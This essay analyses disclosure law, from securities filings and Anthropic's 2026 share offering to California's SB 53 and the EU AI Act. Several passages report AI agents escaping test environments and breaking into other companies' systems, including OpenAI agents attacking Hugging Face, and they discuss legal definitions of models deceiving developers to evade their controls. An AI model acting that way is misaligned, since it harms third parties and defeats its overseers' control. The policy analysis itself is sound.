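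The readers also needed skills that few members of the public have. Someone who simply added up the rosiglitazone trials would have concluded that the drug was safe. Turner knew how to find and read FDA reviews, and the Cochrane team worked through more than 100,000 pages. Even when documents are in good order, disclosing them may therefore have little effect unless someone pays experts to read them.

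Finally, the FDA could put a warning on rosiglitazone and restrict who took it, whether or not GSK agreed. The COMPare team also had good data and careful readers, but only journal editors could correct the papers, and most declined. But the FDA's legal power was not enough on its own. The agency already had GSK's own analysis and took no public action until doctors, patients and legislators could read an independent one.

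## Securities disclosure: what sixty years of studies found

People who read a company's accounts closely can make a lot of money from what they find, whereas the researchers who reanalysed the trials of rosiglitazone and Tamiflu had little to gain financially. Since the 1930s, American law has required companies that sell shares to the public to publish these accounts, and economists have argued since the 1960s about whether the requirement helps.

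### How the system works

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public first files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The statement describes the company's business, its risks, any important lawsuits and who controls it, and includes several years of accounts. SEC staff check the statement for gaps and contradictions but don't normally investigate whether it is true. They send the company written questions, and it amends the document until they have no more. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its November share offering, carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

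After the offering, the company has to keep reporting.

| Document | When the company files it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Registration statement | Before selling shares to the public | Business, risks, lawsuits, major contracts, audited accounts |
| Annual report | 60 to 90 days after the year ends, depending on size | The same subjects, brought up to date |
| Quarterly report | 40 or 45 days after the quarter ends | Unaudited accounts and important changes |
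| Current report | Usually within four business days of an event | Specified events, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor |

An independent accounting firm audits a company's annual accounts by checking samples of transactions and confirming figures with banks and customers. It doesn't audit what the company writes about its technology. An annual report could therefore contain both an audited figure for research spending and a description of safety tests that nobody outside the company has checked.

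People who buy shares in an offering can sue over a false statement or omission in the registration statement without showing that the company meant to mislead them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care. To win a suit over a later report, investors generally have to prove that the company lied or was reckless. The error must always be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important.

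Securities law lets companies keep some trade secrets. They have to file their major contracts, but since 2019 they have been able to black out terms without asking the SEC first, if the terms are immaterial and the company treats them as private. SEC staff can demand the full text and object to what the company removed. When OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4, no official had a comparable right to see them and decide whether competition justified the secrecy.

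### Who reads the filings

Few people read any one filing. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald reported in 2017 that investors requested the average company's annual report from the SEC's website only about 28 times on the day it appeared and the day after. That count excludes automated downloads and any copies investors got elsewhere.

Disclosure can make share prices more accurate even if few people read it, as long as those who do trade on what they learn. Suppose an investor spends $500,000 on research and finds that a company's shares are worth 10% less than their price. The investor borrows shares, sells them for $20 million, and buys them back for $18 million once the price has fallen, making $1.5 million after research costs. Other people can then buy at a more accurate price without having read the disclosures.

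An AI safety researcher who spends months finding a serious flaw in a developer's risk report can hope for a grant or a better reputation, but usually can't sell the finding. Listing the developer on a stock market changes this only for flaws that affect its share price. If a dangerous model would mostly hurt people who could never make the company pay, investors have little financial reason to look for the danger.

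### Did investors benefit?

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, asked in 1964 whether people who bought newly issued shares had done better since Congress created the SEC. He tracked shares issued in 1923–28 and 1949–55 for five years after issue and compared their prices with the market average. In both periods, buyers lost about a fifth of their money relative to the market in the first year. The later issues did significantly better than the earlier ones after three and four years, but not after one, two or five. Stigler concluded that registration had done little for investors.

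The same year, Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied that Stigler's data contained errors and that the corrected figures favoured the SEC. The two periods are also hard to compare, since the Depression and the Second World War came between them. In 1989 Carol Simon found that the law had made little difference to average returns on new shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange, but buyers of new shares traded elsewhere did better after it. Returns also became less scattered, which suggests that buyers knew more about what they were buying.

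George Benston compared companies within the same period. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required companies on the New York Stock Exchange to report their sales, which about 60% of them already did. If investors valued the information, the shares of the other 40% should have moved differently when the requirement arrived. Benston reported in 1973 that they hadn't. His method couldn't detect a benefit that both groups shared, such as a lower risk of fraud across the exchange. The exchange also had its own disclosure rules, so the law may not have added much there.

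The best evidence for a benefit comes from companies that had been under much weaker rules. In 1964 Congress extended the 1934 requirements to larger companies whose shares traded over the counter (through dealers instead of on an exchange). *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compared the companies that had to change most with similar exchange-listed companies, which had followed the rules for decades.

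Greenstone and colleagues found that the most affected companies returned between 11.5% and 22.1% more than the comparison group between when the law was first proposed and when it took effect. Their shares also gained about 3.5% in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. In a shorter article, Greenstone and colleagues concluded that the benefits, as measured by returns, substantially outweighed the cost of complying.

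The 3.5% estimate is easier to trust because it covers only a few weeks. The larger figures depend heavily on choosing the right comparison. Over 100 weeks, an error in that comparison of slightly more than 0.1 percentage points a week would account for all of the 11.5%. Some of the shareholders' gain may also have come from insiders at the same companies, who could no longer enrich themselves so easily. In that case, ordinary investors would still have been better off, but the law would have created less new value than the returns suggest.

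Battalio, Hatch and Loughran (2011), in *Who benefited from the disclosure mandates of the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments?*, raised a more basic objection. They found that most of the over-the-counter companies in earlier studies were already giving investors financial information. They also looked at companies that moved to the New York exchange. Before 1964, moving meant accepting stricter disclosure rules, so if investors valued those rules, announcing a move should have raised a company's share price more before the law than after it. They found no statistically significant difference.

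This objection makes it hard to believe that new information caused the 22.1%. It is a weaker argument against the idea that some companies gained, because a company that publishes accounts voluntarily can stop in a bad year or omit whatever it likes. Together, the studies suggest that compulsory disclosure did little for companies that already disclosed a lot and probably helped investors in some of those that didn't.

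### How companies avoid or dilute the rules

Companies can also respond to a mandate by leaving the market it covers. In 1999 the SEC approved a rule requiring companies quoted on the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic service for small stocks, to file regular reports or be removed. Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz found in 2005 that about three-quarters of the companies that hadn't been filing left, most of them for a less liquid market with no such rule. Companies that had already been filing benefited from higher share prices and easier trading in their shares.

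After the change, nearly all the companies still on the Bulletin Board complied, but the investors most in need of information owned shares in the companies that had left. An AI developer could similarly avoid a rule about released models by keeping a model internal.

Other companies stay too small for the rules to apply. Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu studied SEC rules that apply once a company's public float, the value of the shares held by outsiders, passes a threshold such as $75 million. They found more companies just below the threshold than would be expected if companies ignored it. A company can stay below it by, for example, leaving more of its shares with insiders.

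Ewens, Xiao and Xu used the size of the cluster to infer how much companies will give up to avoid the rules, and estimated that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value. They concluded that these costs explain only a small part of the long decline in the number of American listed companies. Laws that apply only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of compute may create a similar incentive to stay below the threshold.

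Many companies omit what they should report. Gary Peters and Andrea Romi found in 2013 that companies had failed to disclose 72% of the environmental penalties that SEC rules required them to include in their filings. The researchers could count the omissions only because the regulator had published the penalties itself.

A company can comply fully and still make the important parts hard to find. The median annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013, according to Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence. Much of the text stays the same from year to year, so a change may be informative.

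Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen tested this in *Lazy Prices* (2020) by using software to compare every annual and quarterly report from 1995 to 2014 with the same company's report a year earlier. Most changes made the report more negative. Companies that changed a lot of text later had lower profits and more bankruptcies, and their shares did worse than those of companies that changed little. Short-selling shares in companies that changed a lot and buying shares in those that changed little would have earned up to 1.88% a month after adjusting for risk. Returns were largest when the changes were in the section on risks.

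The market barely reacted when the reports came out. In February 2010, for example, the medical company Baxter added warnings to its report about regulators' interest in its infusion pumps. Its shares fell by about a fifth only that spring, when the problem reached the news. Investors could have compared the report with the previous one and had a strong financial motive to do so, yet most apparently didn't. Undisclosed changes to AI safety frameworks should be even easier to miss, because far fewer people are paid to read the frameworks.

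The 1.88% is an upper figure and excludes some trading costs. The gap has probably narrowed since, because traders have read the study too and language models now make such comparisons easy.

### Who uncovers fraud

People who expose fraud often learn of it from sources other than company filings. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the SEC 7%.

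Employees had the best information about fraud but often suffered for revealing it. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that employee lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Financial rewards encouraged employees to come forward. American law lets a person who exposes fraud against the government keep part of the money recovered, which matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% in industries where this reward wasn't generally available. Since 2010 the SEC has had its own reward programme, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million.

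Filings still matter to these informants. An employee who knows that sales are falling has little to report until the company publishes accounts showing that sales rose. Similarly, a detailed public statement from an AI developer about its safety tests would give its staff specific claims they could contradict.

But these 216 cases include only frauds that someone exposed. The same economists later studied clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The clients all had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for old problems. The economists used the number of additional frauds that came to light at these companies to estimate that about two-thirds of corporate fraud normally goes undetected.

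### Moving mine-safety records into financial reports

A law on mine safety provides an unusually clean test of whether financial filings can reduce physical danger. Before it passed, federal inspectors already visited every American mine, and their agency published citations and injuries online. Crowell & Moring's *Mine Safety Disclosures to the SEC* (2014) describes the new requirements in the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law mostly about financial regulation. Listed companies with mines had to repeat their safety records in their financial reports. They also had to file a current report whenever an inspector issued an imminent danger order, meaning that miners faced an immediate risk of death or serious injury.

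*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners reported to the SEC with mines whose owners didn't, before and after the change. The records were already public, so any effect had to come from where people saw them. Chicago Booth's article about the research, *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, gives the main estimates.

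| Measure | Change at mines covered by the rule, relative to others |
|---|---|
| Safety citations | About 11% lower |
| Injuries | 13% lower |
| Productivity | 0.9% lower |

At a mine with 1,000 workers and 30 injuries a year, this would mean about four fewer injuries and a loss of output equal to that of nine workers. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious the injuries are. Woody reports in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that citations fell per hour of inspection, so the drop isn't simply due to inspectors spending less time at these mines.

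Investors seem to have noticed the facts once they appeared in a familiar place. Chicago Booth reports that when a company disclosed a danger order to the SEC as well as on the safety agency's website, the median fall in its share price was 1.4 percentage points larger than when the order appeared only on the website. Mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much, and funds with a social mission reacted especially strongly.

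Large listed companies may instead have improved safety because a disaster had drawn attention to them. In April 2010, three months before the law passed, an explosion killed 29 people at a mine owned by Massey Energy, a listed company. The disaster doesn't explain as easily why share prices reacted to individual danger orders, so the filings probably caused at least part of the improvement.

Woody, a lawyer, objects that the rule covered only the 151 owners in the study that reported to the SEC. She also argues that using investor disclosure to change society strains the idea of materiality. Her first point is a good reason to extend such a rule to private companies. Investors do seem, from the share prices, to have considered the information important, so whether her second point matters probably depends on what one thinks securities law is for.

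In *Identification and generalizability in accounting research*, a published discussion of the study, Glaeser and Guay (2017) examined how far the study can establish when SEC disclosure spreads information more widely. Government inspectors wrote the mining citations, so an investor could compare companies without having to trust them. AI lacks this advantage. If a developer put its own account of its safety tests in an annual report, more people might read it, but they would have no better way of checking it.

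### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's share offering brought a previously private frontier developer under these rules for the first time as a listed company in its own right. Before Anthropic filed, outsiders knew about its finances mainly from its announcements and the press. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a market commentary, gathered the public information and stressed that none of it was audited. One of its sources was a competitor's registration statement, which disclosed Anthropic's largest known contract.

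Anthropic announced on June 1, 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, and it published the statement on October 26. Companies may submit drafts confidentially if they publish the registration statement at least 15 days before they start presenting the offering to investors, and the earlier drafts become public too. The SEC usually releases its questions and the company's answers no sooner than 20 business days after its review ends, which for a mid-November offering means mid-December at the earliest. Outsiders can then see which of Anthropic's claims the SEC staff questioned and what the company changed.

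The filing reveals a great deal about money and computing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand. The commitments equal about 12 years of sales at the third-quarter revenue rate it quotes from Bloomberg, $16.8 billion a quarter. They run over several years, and Anthropic expects to grow, but outsiders can still see from them that it would be very expensive for the company to stop selling or training models, even if its safety framework called for a pause.

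But a developer can use the same chips for training, experiments or answering customers, so its total spending on computing doesn't show how much went into any one model, such as Claude Fable 5. Mowshowitz also explains that the company's apparent $80 billion loss came from revaluing notes as its own value rose, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year.

Anthropic also had to explain who controls it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board. A separate company organised by the seven founders gets 50.1% of the votes on matters put to ordinary shareholders. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anyone who relied on the trust to restrain the company should probably rely on it less.

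The most useful disclosures for safety may be about strategy. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that its core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to rivals if the plan fails. He also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will accept evaluators working inside the company, but will join other measures to control the pace of frontier AI only if the whole industry does. A company can leave such conditions vague in a blog post at little legal risk, but if it misstates them to people buying its shares, it could have to compensate those buyers.

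### Ninety pages of risks

Anthropic wrote that its products could pose an "existential risk to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in the section on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's registration statement. Anthropic's section would take almost five hours to read at 240 words a minute.

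The Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) highlights a warning to investors that the company's models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Yet Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most AI control problems as ordinary, and considerably downplays the danger.

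Both descriptions can be right, because a list of risks seldom gives their probabilities. Congress protects predictions by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings, but not predictions in first-time offerings. Courts may still consider specific warnings when investors sue, so lawyers have good reason to include every danger they can think of. A reader learns that Anthropic considers a catastrophe possible, which it had said for years, but little about whether it thinks the chance is one in ten or one in ten thousand.

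Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that the filing also covers the company's dispute with the Pentagon and the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Court records had already made much of Anthropic's legal exposure public. The company's accounts can add to those records because accounting rules require a company to record a loss from a lawsuit once the loss is probable and the company can estimate the amount. This rule reveals much more about copyright claims than about an AI catastrophe, which has never happened and would cause losses that no accountant can estimate.

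The registration form does not specifically require safety test results, the sources of training data or a count of incidents in which a model escaped control. A developer must include them only if omitting them would mislead investors about something material. An incident that cost Anthropic $100 million would equal less than 0.1% of its $131 billion. Investors might still care about the incident if it made new regulation more likely, but the company is the first to judge whether they would.

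Companies run a legal risk if they describe something as merely possible when it has already happened. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed data from its social network, and its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risks hadn't materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. An AI developer might face a similar case if it warned that its agents "could" attack other people's computers when it knew they already had.

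The rule on reporting cyberattacks fits AI incidents badly. Since 2023, listed companies have had to file a current report within four business days of deciding that a cyberattack on them is material. The rule covers harm to the company's own systems and data. If a listed developer's agents broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did with Hugging Face in July, the rule wouldn't clearly apply unless the agents had also damaged the developer.

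The October filing also lacked third-quarter results. Mowshowitz doesn't think Anthropic was hiding them, because 26 days is too short to prepare them, and he expected a later amendment to include them. He is probably right. The SEC generally accepts accounts for about 135 days after the period they cover, so the June figures would be too old after about November 12, and an offering after that would need newer ones.

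### Other developers' filings

Google and Meta have filed reports for years, but AI development is only one part of their much larger businesses. A safety failure that would dominate a small developer's report might be immaterial to a company that earns most of its money from advertising. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, also filed a registration statement in 2026, but it has to describe its rocket and satellite businesses too.

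Companies that make little besides AI tend to disclose more about what it costs. The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu's prospectus showed that computing made up about 70% of its research spending in the first half of 2025. Developers seldom publish this kind of figure when they release a model.

OpenAI had no public registration statement by early December 2026, but Microsoft, an investor, had disclosed some of its finances. In October 2025, Microsoft reported that its share of OpenAI's losses had reduced its own quarterly profit by $3.1 billion. Microsoft's stake was about 27%, which implies that OpenAI lost around $11.5 billion in three months, though the stake was changing at the time and taxes complicate the calculation. Microsoft published the figure because its shareholders had a right to it, but they had no similar right to know how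 OpenAI's models had behaved in tests.

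## What AI transparency laws require

Since January 1, 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish at least a summary of their safety tests, which securities law doesn't specifically require. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to disclose more, but mostly only to regulators.

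### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53 defines "frontier developer" more narrowly than usual, as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" frontier developer, which has many more duties, must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws.

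The law mainly covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that encouraged many separate suicides would fall outside the definition.

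Legislators narrowed the bill in 2025 to satisfy its opponents. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, according to a committee analysis reproduced by California Compute (2025). According to the California State Assembly, they also excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers.

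### The framework and the release report

A large frontier developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. But the developer chooses the thresholds, tests and safeguards, so it could promise very little and still comply if its framework covered every required topic.

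The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law doesn't require a list of the changes, so readers may have to compare the two versions themselves.

A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. For smaller developers, the report can be little more than the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. All of this can go in a system card. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so, and no developer has to publish the test questions.

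Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the original for five years. The attorney general could seek the original in an investigation, but SB 53 doesn't provide for routine checks like those the SEC makes on redacted contracts.

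### What only the state sees

A developer must publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to others, and giving it to an evaluator doesn't count. For models that stay inside the company, a large developer must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office.

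Frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident is narrow. If thieves steal a model's weights, the developer generally has to report the theft only if it leads to death or injury. If an agent escapes a test and breaks into another company's systems without hurting anyone or causing catastrophic damage, the developer has to report it only if the agent deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

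| Information | What the public gets | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The text, minus redactions | The same |
| Risk assessment for a release | A summary, minus redactions | The same |
| Risk assessment of internal use | Nothing | A confidential summary |
| Critical safety incident | Anonymised, combined information from 2027 | A report within 15 days |
| Warning from an employee | Anonymised, combined information from 2027 | The warning itself, if the employee goes to the attorney general |

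The confidential reports are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists can't get them through a records request. The state is expected to begin publishing its annual summaries by January 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). There are so few large developers that hiding their identities may require removing most of the useful detail.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

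SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing "covered employees" who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The protection covers reports of a violation of SB 53 or of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, including dangers from the company's other general-purpose models, even those below the compute threshold. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

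SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility. An older California statute still protects other engineers who report a crime or other violation, but neither law protects them for reporting dangerous conduct that is legal. SB 53 leaves a lot of such conduct legal.

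Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, which go up to $1 million per violation. A large developer can incur a penalty for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. It can also incur one for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the law, but these penalties don't apply to them.

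A company with $60 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than nine minutes. Repeated violations would cost more, but a large developer probably has more to fear from the publicity and having to hand over documents in court.

### The European approach

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI took effect in August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators and give businesses that build on their models enough information to use them properly. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The Act exempts some open-source models from the first two duties.

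The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", although its developer can contest this. Developers of such models must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories to the safety chapter send the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model that explains why its risks are acceptable. They publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

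The Code also covers more incidents than SB 53. For example, signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, even if no one is hurt.

European officials can therefore ask for many of the details that OpenAI withheld about GPT-4. They must keep trade secrets confidential, so outside researchers may learn nothing from the answers. Confidential disclosure suits information that would help rivals, as long as officials have the time and skill to use it.

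Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $60 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.8 billion. The Commission can also evaluate models itself and restrict their sale. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

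### New York, Illinois and a federal override

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It closely follows SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has since passed a law on the same main subjects: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

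Congress could override all three laws, but it doesn't appear to have done so as of early December 2026. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to replace them, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would override some state laws, according to The Next Web, though the company said it would rewrite that part. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, as saying the draft left out some measures the company would like in law. Mowshowitz objects that the draft was too weak to offer Congress as a starting point, even as a compromise.

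A federal rule could also replace SB 53's incident-reporting requirements without overriding the law. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's. Developers could then comply by following the federal standard, even if it didn't require them to report anything to California.

### Which models exceed the compute threshold?

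California uses compute to identify the most capable models, but compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user backslashN relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that this count includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first run.

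SB 53 counts that later training too, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models were probably not "frontier models" under California law. Anthropic is almost certainly still a frontier developer, because a company needs only one model above the threshold to qualify. Kaplan was describing most models, not all, and a commenter replying to backslashN guesses that the Mythos and Fable models used more compute.

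But many of the duties apply only to models above the threshold. Anthropic can publish a system card for a smaller model, but SB 53 doesn't require one. If the company lost control of such a model and someone died, SB 53 would encourage Anthropic to report the incident but not require it to.

Under SB 53, a model's total compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The EU also counts the compute that one model uses to write training examples for another, which SB 53 doesn't mention. These differences can be important, as three hypothetical models show.

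| Training | Above California's threshold? | Above the EU's threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁵ operations in the first run, then 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning | No (9 × 10²⁵) | Yes |
| The same model after another 2 × 10²⁵ of fine-tuning | Yes (1.1 × 10²⁶) | Yes |
| A small model that takes 8 × 10²⁴ to train, on examples that took a larger model 4 × 10²⁴ to write | No | Yes (1.2 × 10²⁵) |

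Outsiders often can't do this calculation for real models because SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish their training compute. A reader may not know whether a system card is a legal filing or a voluntary publication. When California reviews the law's definitions each year, it must consider whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, but only the Legislature can change the threshold.

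Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations would match the EU's and probably cover most recent Claude models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes a proposed safety threshold at that level because it could raise costs for smaller developers and help better-funded ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, 100 times higher. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would be within a factor of ten of the 10²⁵ threshold.

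Sacks is right that smaller companies can reach 10²⁵ operations. An NVIDIA H100 chip running at about 40% of its capacity performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At $2 an hour per chip, 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million, compared with $140 million for 10²⁶. A start-up can raise $14 million, but a revenue test like California's would still exempt it from the most expensive duties.

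Any fixed compute threshold will also become outdated. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁶ next year and about 3 × 10²⁵ the year after. Regulating companies instead of individual models, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025, would probably be better. A large enough developer's duties could then apply to any of its models that might pose a catastrophic risk, however little compute they took to train.

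### Training data and the xAI lawsuit

The EU and California both require some public disclosure about training data. Under the EU's template, developers must name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer. Developers must also disclose whether they used licensed data, data from their users or AI-generated text. But they can give the total size in broad ranges, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens", so readers can't recalculate the data mix as they could for GPT-3.

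California's AB 2013, which has applied since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. The law covers generative AI released since the start of 2022 and made available to Californians, according to CalMatters' entry on SB 53. It has no compute or revenue threshold, so a small start-up has the same duty as Google. California provides no template, which leaves developers considerable room to be vague.

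xAI sued to block AB 2013 at the end of December 2025. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak and is too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that details of a dataset could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not explained specifically enough what made its own data different from its competitors'. This was a preliminary ruling, so xAI could still win with better evidence.

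Earlier cases lend some support to xAI's trade-secret argument. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government can owe compensation if it discloses a company's secret data after promising to keep it confidential. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies' ingredient lists public, because publication would have destroyed the value of their recipes. A list of data sources reveals much less than a complete recipe, but the exact mix of data might reveal nearly as much. SB 53 largely avoids the problem by letting developers redact trade secrets.

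SB 53 may be more vulnerable on compelled speech. American courts give governments more freedom to make companies disclose plain facts about a product than to make them state opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X Corp., the social media company, against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court thought this forced companies to express views on controversial subjects. Whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe is partly a matter of judgement, unlike the factual question of where its developer got its data. The state's best reply is that SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds and doesn't require them to say that their products are dangerous.

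### Disclosure as a source of evidence

Supporters of SB 53 defend it partly as a way to learn what stronger rules should contain. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. Under SB 53, developers design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, while officials check the claims and learn from incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, so they know the subject well but aren't entirely independent.

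This argument is persuasive for a technology that changes so quickly. A law that prescribed particular tests in 2023 would probably be obsolete by now. Complying should also take large developers little extra work, since most of them already published safety frameworks voluntarily.

SB 53's main weakness is that it gives officials few ways to check what developers report. It doesn't require developers to run the same tests, so officials can't easily compare one company's results with another's. It also doesn't set up routine inspections or require the independent audits that were in the original bill. Officials could receive a summary of internal risks every three months and have no test data they could use to dispute it.

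Newsom's government has already concluded that California needs more than disclosure. In November 2026, it recommended that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, expand incident reporting, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on other companies' platforms. Those incidents support the case for SB 53 as a source of evidence only if reports filed under the law gave the state information about them that it wouldn't have got from the companies' blog posts or the victims.

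## What the first year of AI mandates produced

In their first year, the California and EU laws gave outsiders new documents, which they used to find places where a company seemed to have departed from its own policy. There is much less evidence that the laws changed how developers build, test or contain their models. The California office that receives incident reports said the state's law, SB 53, didn't require OpenAI to report its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to the state.

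### Frameworks for compliance

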